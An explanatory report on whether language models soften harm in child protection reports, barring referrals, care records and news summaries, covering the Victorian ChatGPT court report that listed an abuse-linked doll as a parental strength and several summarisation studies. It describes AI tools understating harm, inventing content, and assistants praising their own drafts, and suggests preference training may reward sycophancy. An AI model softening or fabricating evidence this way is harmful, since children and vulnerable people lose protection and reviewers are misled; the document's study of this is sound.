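# Do Language Models Soften Evidence of Harm? Positivity and Charitable Reframing in Risk Assessments, Incident Reports and Case Files

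## What does it mean to soften an assessment of harm?

People in many professions now use large language models, computer programs that produce text, to draft, summarise and check documents. Some of these documents exist to state harm plainly, such as a social worker's report to a court about a child in danger, a hospital's account of an accident, or a reviewer's verdict on a flawed study. Regulators and researchers have begun to ask whether language models make the harm in such documents look smaller than it is. One reason for the suspicion is that developers train the models by rewarding answers that people like, and people may like gentle answers. The evidence is mixed, and some models err towards severity.

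An invented case shows what softening looks like. A school nurse writes this note about a six-year-old:

> On 3 March I saw four round bruises on Mia's upper arm. Mia said her stepfather grabbed and shook her because she had wet the bed. Her mother told me she keeps Mia off school "until it doesn't show". Risk: high.

Someone, or some program, then turns the note into a paragraph for the file:

> In early March the school nurse noticed some marks on Mia's arm, following an incident at home about bedwetting. Mia's mother is attentive to her recovery and keeps her at home when she needs rest. Risk: medium.

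Softening is any change that makes harm look less serious than the evidence supports, and the second version contains four kinds of it. The first is milder wording, which turns "four round bruises" into "some marks" and grabbing and shaking a child into "an incident". The second is omission, since the second version leaves out the stepfather and the fact that Mia herself named him. The third is charitable reframing, in which a writer presents a fact that points to harm as neutral or as a strength. The mother's habit of keeping Mia out of sight points to concealment and perhaps to earlier injuries, but the second version presents it as attentive care. The fourth is a risk rating one level lower.

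Charitable reframing does more damage than leaving the same fact out, because the reframed fact counts in the family's favour. In one child protection case, a court report drafted with ChatGPT listed among the parents' strengths a doll that the father had used for sexual purposes, according to *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) by OVIC, the privacy regulator of the Australian state of Victoria.

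The four kinds of softening also make one another harder to notice. "Medium" is a reasonable rating for the softened paragraph alone, so a supervisor who reads only that paragraph has no reason to object. The supervisor would have to read the nurse's note to see what changed.

### What these documents are for

A protective assessment is a document used to decide whether a person needs protection. The Victorian court report is one example. OVIC explains that it must give the Children's Court enough information and analysis to decide whether a child needs protection and, if so, which order to make. It covers the events that led to the application, the worker's concerns, the family's strengths, a risk assessment and a recommendation. The team manager who signs the report and the court that acts on it were not present when the worker visited the family, so they rely on what the worker wrote.

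An adversarial assessment, such as a charge report, an audit finding or a critical review, makes or tests a case against a person, an organisation or a piece of work. In England and Wales, the investigating police officer summarises the case in a form called the MG3, which a senior colleague, the "gatekeeper", checks before it goes to the prosecutor who decides on charges. The accused will have later chances to answer, but if the officer understates the accusation, the prosecutor may never see the full case.

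Professional writers in both fields learn to sound neutral, but a neutral-sounding account can still misrepresent the evidence. Lynn and Canning (2021), in *Additions, Omissions, and Transformations in Institutional 'Retellings' of Domestic Violence*, studied MG3 forms from Devon and Cornwall and found that the investigating officers wrote all of them in a dry, impersonal style, with phrases such as "it was explained that". This style makes the officers seem to be merely passing the events along. Yet they still chose what to include, and a verb such as "claims" was enough to cast doubt on a speaker.

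*Police reporting can undermine domestic violence victims, language analysis shows* (Canning, 2021) gives an example of the calm style from one file in that research. In his first notes, the officer wrote that a husband "became aggressive and threw the computer equipment at her", and that it struck his wife's leg. In the officer's MG3, the husband was "perhaps a little agitated as he was tired", and he "swung the computer around catching her on the leg". The gatekeeper then wrote that "an argument develops" and that the husband swung the computer "towards his wife". Nobody used a heated or partisan word, but each retelling included less evidence of intent, which a prosecutor must prove in an assault.

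The sample is small, with usable forms for thirteen of the eighteen domestic violence cases recorded in one month of 2010. All eighteen cases ended in a "simple caution", a formal warning without prosecution, so the study has no charged cases for comparison and cannot establish that the wording led to the cautions. It does document how much an officer's account of a fact can change between his notes and his report.

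### When a charitable reading is right

A charitable description of the people in a file is often correct. Sometimes the evidence is thin. If the nurse had seen only one fading mark on Mia's shin and Mia had said nothing, "a mark" would be accurate and a "high" rating would be wrong. Fairness to an accused person also calls for restraint. Until a court has decided, a report should say "Mia said her stepfather shook her", because "her stepfather shook her" asserts more than anyone has established. Some families also have real strengths, which a court needs to know about before it separates a child from its parents.

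A text softens an assessment of harm when it supports a less serious conclusion than the evidence does. Suppose one competent reader has only the finished text and another has everything the writer had. If the first would leave Mia at home and the second would not, the writer has softened the evidence, even if each sentence sounds fair. The same comparison can show that a text exaggerates the harm.

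Whether an assessment was softened depends on the evidence available when it was made, not on what happened afterwards. This matters in disputed cases. Jadwiga Leigh, a social work academic at Lancaster University, discusses one that England's Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel had cited as an example of excessive optimism. A mother had received one negative psychological assessment and then a positive one. Professionals let her baby go home, and later a third child, whom she killed when the child was eight months old. The panel believed that a wish to keep the family together had led professionals to dismiss "overwhelming evidence". Leigh answers that they had followed the most recent expert opinion, and calls this "realistic hope". Leigh and the panel disagree about what the evidence supported on the day of the decision, and the child's death cannot settle that question.

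### How a language model learns to write

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. The first, pretraining, starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers and an enormous body of text. The program uses these numbers to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. An automatic procedure then compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the result is a base model, which continues any text it receives in a similar manner. If it receives the first half of a blunt police statement, it will tend to continue in the same blunt style.

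A base model is awkward to use, so developers turn it into a chat model, one that answers requests as an assistant would. They usually train it first on examples of good answers. They then use preference training, which pushes the model towards answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate more highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. The developer then adjusts the chat model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

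This makes models much more useful. It also makes the raters' approval the standard, and a rater who compares two summaries of Mia's case may never have seen the nurse's note. The rater may prefer the gentler summary if it reads better. If that happens often enough, training will reward gentle wording whether or not it is accurate. The same process could encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. So far this is only a plausible mechanism. A model might also learn mild phrasing in pretraining from the many official documents that people have already softened, or it might be following a user's request for a professional tone.

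### Poor judgment and high thresholds

Suppose a children's service assesses a hundred families, and in twenty of them a child is in real danger. One assessor ranks the families perfectly, with the twenty dangerous cases at the top, but writes "high risk" only for the first five. The other fifteen dangerous cases receive false reassurance, meaning that the assessor has called a harmful situation safe. The assessor's discrimination, the ability to tell serious cases from minor ones, is excellent, but the threshold, the amount of evidence the assessor requires before calling a case serious, is too high. Lowering the threshold to include the top twenty families would correct all fifteen errors.

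Another assessor ranks the families almost at random. Flagging five of them will catch about one child in danger. Flagging fifty will catch about ten but also raise about forty false alarms, where the assessor calls a safe situation harmful. This assessor needs to get better at telling harmful situations from safe ones, and changing the threshold won't do that.

Softening can come from either fault. A model may rank the note about Mia no higher than a note about a scraped knee, or it may rank the note correctly but label it only "medium". Telling the model to be stricter could fix the second fault, but it would mostly add false alarms if the model had the first.

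*Can Social Workers Estimate the Likelihood of Future Actions and Events?* (Wilkins and Meindl, 2023) describes how agencies respond to a scandal over a missed case by lowering the threshold for intervention. They then investigate more families, and a growing share of the investigations lead to no further action. Lowering the threshold moves the injustice from one group of people to another, and only better judgment reduces both missed cases and unnecessary investigations.

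### How people soften

Language models should be compared with human writers, since a person would usually write the draft if a model didn't. The officers in Devon and Cornwall wrote their forms twelve years before ChatGPT appeared.

Judges also soften accounts of harm, even after a conviction has settled the main facts. In *Telling it like it isn't*, Coates and Wade (2004) examined 64 Canadian judgments against men convicted of sexual assault and found 208 statements that attributed the assault to a psychological cause. Drink or drugs accounted for 35 per cent and sexual drive for 31 per cent, with upbringing, stress and loss of temper among the rest. By their count, 97 per cent of the explanations hid the violence or reduced the offender's responsibility. That figure depends partly on their view that violence is deliberate, and Canadian law requires judges to weigh the offender's degree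 of responsibility, so some of these remarks belonged in a judgment. Their point about wording is harder to dismiss. "He kissed her" and "he forced his mouth against hers" could describe the same physical act, but only the second presents it as something that warrants legal intervention.

In child protection, the best-known account of human leniency is the "rule of optimism". Robert Dingwall, John Eekelaar and Topsy Murray introduced the phrase in *The Protection of Children* (1983). The study followed numerous British cases from the first detection of ill-treatment to their resolution, according to its later publisher, Quid Pro Books. In Social Science Space's *The Rule of Optimism* (2013), Dingwall explains that health and social services had to filter a large population of children with poor lives down to the very few who became candidates for legal action. They had neither the money nor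 the public backing to intervene in every troubled family, in a country that values family privacy. The "rule" was a set of principles to live by, like the rule of a monastic order, but unwritten.

In practice it meant that staff were "required if possible, to think the best of parents", a line that Revell and Burton's *Supervision and the Dynamics of Collusion* quotes from the book. The paper describes two ideas behind it. Under "cultural relativism", professionals tolerated harmful behaviour, such as the neglect of children in poor districts, because it was common in a community. "Natural love" was the belief that parents instinctively protect their children, and it led to charitable reframing. Once a worker had seen signs of attachment between parent and child, the worker was less likely to read contrary evidence correctly.

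Later writers changed the meaning of "the rule of optimism". Starting with the 1985 inquiry into the death of a child, Jasmine Beckford, official reviews treated the rule as a failing of individual workers, who supposedly "focus on adults' strengths" and explain away the rest. Revell and Burton call it a psychological defence mechanism. Dingwall objects to this reading because it blames front-line staff for a limit set by society and its agencies. In the terms used above, the 1983 study described a high threshold that organisations could hardly avoid, while its successors describe workers who cannot recognise the evidence in front of them, a different problem that needs a different remedy.

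The evidence for the psychological version is weaker than its popularity suggests. The English review panel found "optimism bias" in 32 per cent of the 538 rapid reviews it read. But its reviewers already knew how each case had ended, and the collection left out families in which the same optimism had turned out well. Leigh reports that the researchers Martin Kettle and Sharon Jackson make a similar criticism, calling the rule a "seductive" explanation. *Avoidable and unavoidable mistakes in child protection work* analysed 45 inquiry reports. In 42 per cent of them, the inquiry did not criticise the social workers. In the rest, the persistent error was that workers were slow to revise their views. Workers who start with a negative view of a family can make the same mistake.

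Social workers can also err on the side of alarm. Dingwall recalls the Cleveland cases of 1987, when the public accused professionals of taking children from loving parents. Wilkins and Meindl collected 21,193 estimates from 581 English social workers, who read referrals and judged the chance of various later events. Events that the workers rated at 80 per cent or more happened about 60 per cent of the time, and events they rated below 20 per cent happened about 13 per cent of the time. The events they rated as more likely did happen more often, but their estimates were mostly too high. Many of the events were procedural, such as a strategy meeting or a parent's attendance at an appointment, so the workers were not overestimating harm as such. Wilkins and Meindl suggest that workers have learned to avoid the mistake the public punishes them for.

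Leniency means giving better grades or lower risk levels than a sound reference standard supports, and it has the longest record in staff appraisal. In *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings*, Cheng, Hui and Cascio (2017) list eight explanations that psychologists proposed more than half a century ago. For example, a manager may fear that the employee will see a bad rating or that it will reflect badly on the manager, or may belong to a culture in which people approve by habit. In their own study of 72 estate agents in Hong Kong, the more extroverted and agreeable raters gave their colleagues more generous marks. *Examination of Performance Appraisal Behavior Structure* cites research in which raters were more lenient when they believed that promotions or pay rises depended on the result.

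Most of these motives require a relationship, such as a social worker's with a family they must visit again next week, or a manager's with their team. A language model has no such relationship to protect, but it was trained on text written by people who did.

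## What has gone wrong when professionals used language models to write about harm?

The Victorian court report that listed a doll among the parents' strengths is the clearest documented case of softening. Many of the other incidents in social work and policing that have worried courts and regulators involve different faults. A model may invent something nobody said, which can make a situation look worse as easily as better. It may omit a fact, which softens an account only if the fact pointed to harm. A worker may breach a family's privacy by typing their details into a public website, even if the model's text is accurate. A single incident can combine several of these faults.

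### The doll

The case began when child protection staff in Victoria learned that a young child's parents faced charges relating to sexual offences. The alleged offences were not against the child. Within days the staff investigated, concluded that the child was at unacceptable risk and applied to the Children's Court, which made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care.

In or around September 2023, a child protection worker wrote the report to support the application. According to OVIC, one passage stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage cited the same doll as a notable strength, because the parents had supported the child's development by providing "age-appropriate toys".

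The Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, which runs the service, found more softening around this passage. The worker's report called the sexual behaviour "alleged misconduct" and credited the adults with caring, supportive parenting. "Alleged" is fair while charges are pending, but "misconduct" also covers much less serious acts, such as padding expenses. Elsewhere, simplistic analysis made the possible long-term effects on the child seem less significant. The department concluded that the text understated the risk of sexual and psychological harm and could have led the service to do too little.

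The team manager reviewed and signed the report, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it, noticed the strange language and poor risk assessment, and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department then arranged with the court to withdraw the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the faulty version had not changed any decision about the child.

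The manager could see the problem without the worker's notes because the document contained both descriptions of the doll. If the worker had left out how the father used it, "age-appropriate toys" would have looked like an ordinary entry in a list of strengths, and the lawyer would have had only the odd style as a reason for suspicion.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to make the work look more professional, for example by turning bullet points into full paragraphs. The worker claimed to have removed all names first. OVIC did not accept this, partly because names appeared throughout the suspect passages and colleagues had seen the worker type clients' names into ChatGPT. The worker had therefore disclosed information about the child, the parents and a carer to OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT. This was a privacy breach, separate from the error in ChatGPT's description of the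 doll.

### The search for other cases

Senior staff then reviewed 796 cases the worker's unit had handled over twelve months. In 100 of them, they found signs that someone might have used ChatGPT for court reports, case notes, case plans or risk assessments. This is a count of suspected use, and the number of softened documents could be much smaller.

The count also isn't evidence that ChatGPT writes too kindly about families. The reviewers treated "overly positive descriptors" as a sign of ChatGPT, along with American spelling and nonsensical references, so they were bound to find excessive praise in some of the documents they attributed to it. They could have included a social worker with a gushing style among the 100 and missed a softened report written in plain prose.

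The reviewers told OVIC that they often could not tell ChatGPT's work from the unit's existing poor practice, and they sometimes disagreed about the same document. They judged that none of the other cases could have affected the assessment of risk as seriously as the court report did. OVIC agreed after reading nine samples.

Some of the extracts that OVIC published appear too favourable and others too harsh. One praises a woman's "genuine care and unwavering dedication to the child's wellbeing". Another describes a home with stained carpets, "a thick layer of dust" and mildew on the walls, and ends with the remark that "cleaning and organizing had taken a backseat in this chaotic household". If ChatGPT expanded a short note such as "house dirty and untidy" into that passage, it exaggerated the neglect. But the house may really have looked like that, and only the notes from the visit could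 show whether it did.

Nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13 per cent of its workforce, opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The logs do not record what they typed. In April 2024 the chief information officer emailed all of them to ask how they used such tools, and ten replied. Their examples, which included translation and essay writing, do not indicate how many of the others had written about families.

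### How could a doll become a strength?

OVIC attributes the passage about the doll to ChatGPT, which predicts likely words and failed to understand the context. OVIC considered the passage so inappropriate that nobody could reasonably expect a human practitioner to have written it. But police officers and judges have softened accounts of violence without any software, which weakens that argument. The worker's admission is better evidence that ChatGPT played a part, though it doesn't explain how the doll came to be described as a strength.

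Neither OVIC nor the department ever saw the prompts. An employer cannot look into a worker's ChatGPT account, and the worker resigned, which limited the department's inquiries. At least two accounts fit what is known:

- The worker pasted in the whole file and asked for a section on the family's strengths. ChatGPT then had the information about the father and still presented the doll as a good sign, which would be charitable reframing by the model.
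- The worker typed a few bullet points, such as "doll, picture books, own bedroom", and asked for a paragraph. ChatGPT then knew nothing about the father, and almost any writer with the same list would have produced a sentence about suitable toys. The fault would lie with the list, and with whoever failed to compare the finished sections.

The worker's remark about bullet points makes the innocent list a serious possibility. The worker might also have asked for a positive tone.

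The form may be part of the cause, since it has a heading for the family's strengths. A model will usually write something under a heading, and if the family has few strengths, it may list whatever objects the file mentions. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same file with the heading, without it, and with explicit permission to answer "none identified". If the model listed toys as strengths only when the form required it to name some, the department could fix much of the problem by changing the form.

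The case also involved the ChatGPT of September 2023, which was far less capable than current models. Current models may be much better at connecting a toy on one page with an act of abuse on another, but they could still soften evidence in less obvious ways. A lawyer noticed this report because it was so strange, and subtler softening is less likely to reach a regulator.

### The ban and its end date

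OVIC enforces privacy law, so it judged the department under two privacy principles. One requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, and the other to keep it secure. The softening fell under the accuracy principle because the report misdescribed the parents' behaviour and the danger to the child.

The deputy commissioner found serious breaches of both principles and issued a compliance notice on 3 September 2024. The notice required the department to forbid child protection staff from using web-based AI writing tools. It also required the department to block fifteen named services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly, from 5 November 2024 until 5 November 2026, and to keep staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. OVIC considered the risks in child protection too great for guidance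 alone, but it allowed the department to apply for changes to the notice if the models or the department's own controls improved.

The department accepted the two breaches and called the case "an isolated incident". It also said that OVIC had not found any staff using such tools for sensitive work, but OVIC replied that it had.

In October 2024 Georgie Crozier, a member of the state parliament, asked the children's minister, Lizzie Blandthorn, to guarantee that the department had identified every document that staff might have drafted with AI. The transcript, Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024), records that Blandthorn had asked the department the same question. She did not give the guarantee, but answered that the department was carrying out OVIC's requirements.

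The department owed OVIC four progress reports, the last due in September 2026. OVIC's page on the case dates from September 2024 and includes none of them. Neither body appears to have announced whether the blocks ended on 5 November 2026 or continued. Nobody mentioned the notice when the information commissioner, Sean Morrison, appeared before a parliamentary committee in February 2026, according to Parliament of Victoria's *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies 2023/24 and 2024/25* (2026). Morrison told the committee that his office now relied more on preliminary inquiries, which take less time than formal investigations. These inquiries may also produce fewer public accounts with this much detail.

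In June 2026 OVIC published new guidance for public servants. *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) cites the case to illustrate privacy problems, and a companion document covers "enterprise" tools, which an organisation licenses for its own staff. An enterprise tool may keep a family's details from leaking, but it can soften evidence as easily as a public one.

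### An assessment that "avoids advocacy"

*Cornwall County Council v M* [2026] EWFC 306, a case from south-west England, involved such a secure tool. The council had applied for care orders for three children. The family court had already found that the parents had physically abused two of them and an older sibling, and that the abuse was extensive. The father wanted relatives abroad to bring the children up. An independent social worker wrote five assessments of the parents and relatives, counting later additions. The social worker's expert opinion would usually carry more weight than that of the council's own staff.

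The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) quotes the judgment. The first assessment did not mention AI. In the second, the social worker said that she had used Copilot in a limited way, that it had played no part in her professional analysis, and that she had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. The judge had no significant objection to using Copilot to transcribe conversations or correct grammar and spelling. However, the social worker's later reports contained remarks that read like an assistant's comments on its own drafts. They included a recommendation for a version that was "about half the length", that "avoids advocacy" and that was "more likely to withstand cross-examination", and praise for wording that "keeps the tone balanced and analytical".

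These remarks suggest that the edit was meant, in part, to make the text shorter, calmer and harder to attack in court, whether a person chose those aims or the program followed them by default. Most of this is reasonable. An expert is there to help the court and should not argue for one side, and the same comment includes praise for the new version for not "overstating the evidence". But neither quoted remark mentions checking that the shorter version kept every important fact, and the material removed when the report was cut in half could have been repetition or evidence.

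Wanting to withstand cross-examination can also make writers vague. A barrister can challenge "four round bruises" with a photograph that shows three, but "some marks" is almost impossible to disprove, so a writer who wants only to avoid contradiction will tend to assert less.

None of this proves that the edit softened the evidence. The assessments dealt partly with relatives who might take the children, so the "advocacy" in an earlier draft may have been on the family's behalf, and removing it would then have made the assessment harsher. The remarks also don't show what the social worker asked for, since assistants often describe their own work in flattering terms that nobody requested. Comparing the drafts with each other and with the evidence would show whether the edit softened it. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the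 Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, recommended in October 2026 that people declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports. A court would know to be careful with a declared document, but the declaration would not show what the edit had removed.

### Summaries of barring referrals

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) has made a language model part of its official procedure. The DBS keeps the lists of people legally barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers in these fields must by law refer staff who may be dangerous, and a caseworker first triages the referrals. In its business plan for 2025–26, the DBS said it would use AI to free up staff for "more timely barring decisions".

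In October 2026 the service published a transparency record for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. Public bodies use these records to disclose the algorithms they use. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. The tool uses three models. One searches the evidence for relevant passages, another describes any images, and the third, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, writes the summary. Each point in the summary cites the document it came from. The summary is attached when the caseworker first opens the file.

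The DBS tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. About 16 caseworkers now use it to handle some 1,200 referrals a month, or about 75 each. According to the record, they still review the evidence and make every decision themselves. The DBS has not published a figure for the tool's accuracy, and no error has come to light, so this case shows only that the tool could have softened evidence.

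The safeguards are better suited to catching invention than softening. The DBS lists inaccuracies, omissions and unsupported conclusions among the risks. Its automatic checks test whether each statement follows from the evidence and stays close to the passages retrieved by the search. Such a check should reject "Mia has a broken arm" as a summary of the nurse's note. It could easily accept "the nurse noticed some marks on Mia's arm", because four round bruises are marks. It could also pass a summary that never mentions the stepfather, because the note would still support every sentence in it.

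Illingworth also points out that if the search misses a page, the summary can still agree perfectly with the passages the search did find, and every citation will open the right document. Only a person who reads the whole file would discover the omission. The DBS requires caseworkers to review the source material and checks the quality of a sample of cases, but Illingworth objects that it tries to prevent over-reliance on the summary by telling people not to rely on it too much.

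An error towards leniency is also less likely to be discovered at this stage than an exaggeration. When the DBS intends to bar someone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so they can challenge anything exaggerated. If a softened summary leads a caseworker to close a referral, the person under suspicion has no reason to complain, and the children that person works with will probably never hear of it.

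### Transcription tools and police reports

Many British social workers now use software that records and transcribes conversations, and often summarises them. Partly as a result, family court documents "frequently contain AI-generated content", according to a lecture given in April 2026 (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026).

According to Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (2026), Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of the legal charity JUSTICE, explained that when the sound is poor or a silence is long, the tools' language model helps to fill the gap with plausible text. She called this a "hallucination risk" that developers had accepted "as a design choice" to improve performance. JUSTICE is also concerned that some of the tools delete the recording within 30 days as standard.

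In Lefley's main example, a summary made matters look worse by stating that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts when they had not. In a care case, a council could use such a statement as evidence that a child was at risk. The example comes from a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which interviewed 39 social workers with experience of the tools across 17 local authorities (Browne Jacobson, *AI transcription in social work records*, 2026). Interviews can show that such errors happen, but not how often, or whether they more often overstate harm or understate it. The councils may not know either. The institute described current approaches to evaluation and ethics as "limited and light-touch" (Local Government Lawyer, *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*).

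Gap-filling could also soften a transcript. If a father mutters a threat that the microphone barely catches, a program that supplies the most probable words may replace it with something ordinary. This is a conjecture, and the invented suicidal thoughts show that the most probable words in a social work interview are not always the mildest.

Deleting the audio makes either error hard to correct. A parent who says "I never said that" may be right, but the court will have no recording to check. Lefley adds that a parent who did say it could falsely blame the software. Softening may also go unchallenged, because a parent whose threat was written up as "expressed frustration" will not ask for a correction, and a social worker who gives evidence months later may no longer remember the original words.

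Police forces face the same problem with statements and interviews. Lefley notes that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, stress in their joint procedure that the original audio should be kept when they use AI for transcription. Browne Jacobson also mentions a West Midlands Police intelligence report that included information fabricated by AI. That incident shows the risk of fabrication, but it provides little evidence about whether models understate violence.

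An audit of softening in police reports or workplace incident reports would have to compare the recording, the model's draft and the version the officer or manager signed. It would also need reports people wrote unaided, because the officers in Devon and Cornwall softened their accounts without any software.

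## Does bad news become milder when a model summarises, rewrites or reports it?

Incidents like the Victorian court report rarely show how a harmful fact came to be described as harmless, because the prompt or the worker's notes are missing. In an experiment, researchers have both the input and the output, so they can count how often the model's version is milder than the original and how often it is harsher. Most of these experiments use news articles, essays or product reviews, and they usually measure tone. Tone is a limited guide to softening, because a model can cut angry adjectives without removing any facts about the harm, and it can leave out the most important fact even when the tone stays grave.

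### News summaries with less anger

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the built-in summary features of three web browsers: Google Chrome, which uses Google's Gemini; Microsoft Edge, which uses Copilot; and Comet, from the search company Perplexity. In February and March 2026, they had each browser summarise the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets, producing 41,331 summaries.

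A classifier, a program trained to sort texts into categories, then labelled each article and summary as negative or not. It counts a text as negative if it conveys emotions such as sadness or disgust, insults or mocks someone, or is strongly critical. A language model, GPT-5.2, separately rated anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong. The researchers checked these labels against a person's on 25 articles and their 75 summaries.

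| Measure | Reduced, among articles that had it | Introduced, among articles that lacked it | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% | 85% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% | 80% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% | 74% |

About half the articles were negative to begin with, so for every summary that turned negative, nearly four lost their negativity. Classifier errors would cause some changes in both directions, but they are unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. Length may explain part of the imbalance, because a summary has less room for the insult or gloomy quotation that triggers a negative label. The study did not include human summaries of the same articles, which would show how much negativity disappears through shortening alone.

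It is harder to tell whether the summaries softened any harm. Suppose a columnist writes that a girl died because of "a monstrous, shameful failure". One summary reads "Social workers missed three warnings before the girl died", and another reads "The article discusses a girl's death and the role of social services". The classifier might label both of these calmer versions as neutral, but only the second leaves out what went wrong.

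Some of the results suggest that substantive criticism often survives summarising. Articles favourable to Republicans received more neutral summaries 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 22.6 per cent for articles hostile to them. After reading a sample, Xia and colleagues concluded that praise often depended on framing and one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses, whereas criticism was more often part of an article's substance. But for articles about Democrats the rates were almost equal, at 34.9 and 33.3 per cent, so criticism does not always survive better than praise.

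The results for crime, the topic closest to a case file, are also mixed. Negative articles about crime were more likely to receive neutral summaries than negative articles in a miscellaneous comparison group. But the browsers introduced fear into crime stories about as often as they reduced it.

When summaries became more negative than the original articles, the models had seldom invented anything. Xia and colleagues read 159 neutral articles for which all three browsers had produced negative summaries. Typically, the article developed a criticism gradually and with context, while the summaries stated it directly and dropped most of the context. They found similar changes in articles whose summaries had become more fearful. One of these, from MSNBC, discussed a proposal to send Americans "DOGE dividend checks" over 20 paragraphs, with detailed calculations and quotations from both sides.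 The summaries opened by stating that the payments would almost certainly not happen. Another article began by reporting that a fire was under control, but its summaries began with the fire breaking out.

The same thing could happen to a family's file. If a summary reports a child's injury but omits that the mother took the child to hospital at once and told the doctors everything, the family looks more dangerous than it is. A summary that includes her response but leaves out the cause of the injury makes the family look safer than it is. Shortening a text can therefore produce either error, depending on which facts the model omits.

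### The same needs, described for a man and a woman

Research on care records comes closer to protective assessment. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, used social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people, taken from a London council's records. Rickman made a second version of each record, changing only the person's gender. For example, "Mrs Smith", an 87-year-old who could not move around her flat unaided, became "Mr Smith". Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings. Any consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries had to come from the model.

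Gemma, a Google model released in 2024, described women's needs more mildly than men's. Its summaries of the men's versions contained about 5 per cent more words about physical health and 8 per cent more about mental health. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. "Despite", which often introduced a remark about how well someone was coping, appeared 478 times for men and 753 for women.

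The paired summaries illustrate these counts. In one pair, the man was "unable to access the community", while the woman was able to manage her daily activities "despite her mobility issues and memory problems". This resembles charitable reframing, since the woman's summary presents a limitation as evidence that she is coping. In another pair, the man went into hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman's summary reduced these three illnesses to "health complications". Gemma also tended to begin women's summaries by describing the document, with phrases such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", whereas a man's summary would state his needs.

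The gap came mainly from details that Gemma left out of the women's summaries, rather than from illnesses it invented for men. Rickman searched the records and summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis.

Llama 3, a Meta model from the same year, showed no significant difference between men and women on any of the measures. Its summaries could still have been inaccurate, because the men's and women's summaries would also have matched if Llama 3 had toned down every record by the same amount. Rickman's method detects unequal treatment, but detecting softening in general also requires comparing each summary with its record.

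The other two models, BART and T5, date from 2019. By contrast, they sometimes described the woman more negatively than the man. In one pair, T5 described the man as "fine" and the woman as "dishevelled", in dirty and scruffy clothes. BART's summary of another woman said that she continued to make "unwise decisions" about her care, but the man's version did not include this remark.

These differences matter because councils allocate care according to need. A manager with many new cases may use the summaries to decide who should get a visit first. Gemma described one man as having a "complex medical history" and needing a high level of care, while the woman's summary only listed topics such as her mobility and personal care. The man looks more urgent, although the two records describe the same needs. Rickman expects later in-person assessments to correct some of these impressions, but probably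 not all. The study did not measure care decisions, so the effect on who receives care remains a prediction.

Rickman's study also didn't test how models describe abuse. It excluded records that mentioned domestic violence, because swapping the gender could change the situation as well as the person. The harm in the remaining records was mostly illness and disability, with no wrongdoer for a model to describe charitably. All four models are now old, so the results don't show what a council would get from a current one.

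### Positivity, or a pull towards neutral?

If models simply preferred good news, they would make all kinds of text more cheerful. Experiments with older models found a more complicated pattern.

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, two small Llama models and Microsoft's Phi-3 mini summarise 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 reviews of electronic goods. GPT-4o mini then classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. All four models made the interviews milder more often than harsher, but for most of them the difference was small. Depending on the model, 8.9 to 13.1 per cent of interview summaries moved from negative to neutral, and 7.3 to 8.6 per cent moved from neutral to negative. Including the rarer shifts to and from positive, 11.6 to 16.4 per cent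 became milder and 9.8 to 10.6 per cent became harsher.

With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6.2 to 7.4 per cent of summaries by three of the models and 21.2 per cent of those by Phi-3 mini. Alessa and colleagues concluded that the models toned down praise. However, these are percentages of all summaries, and shoppers often write favourable reviews. If the sample contained more praise than criticism, this change could be the most common even if the models toned down both at the same rate.

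These findings could reflect a tendency to make text more neutral. News is often grim, so this would make summaries of it milder, but it would also make summaries of enthusiastic reviews less favourable. The tendency would be harmless in many settings, but a child protection file consists largely of bad news, so making it more neutral would soften it. A model could therefore understate danger in these files without any general preference for positive language.

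Studies of rewriting give mixed support to the idea that models make bad news milder. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked several models to improve student essays and short arguments. The English texts became less positive on average, while a set of very short German texts became more positive. The model they studied most closely, Llama 3.1 70B, made somewhat under half the texts more negative and a little over a quarter more positive. The texts were mildly positive on average before rewriting and still positive afterwards, but less so. Huber and Niklaus found no positivity bias and thought the model was moving texts towards neutral.

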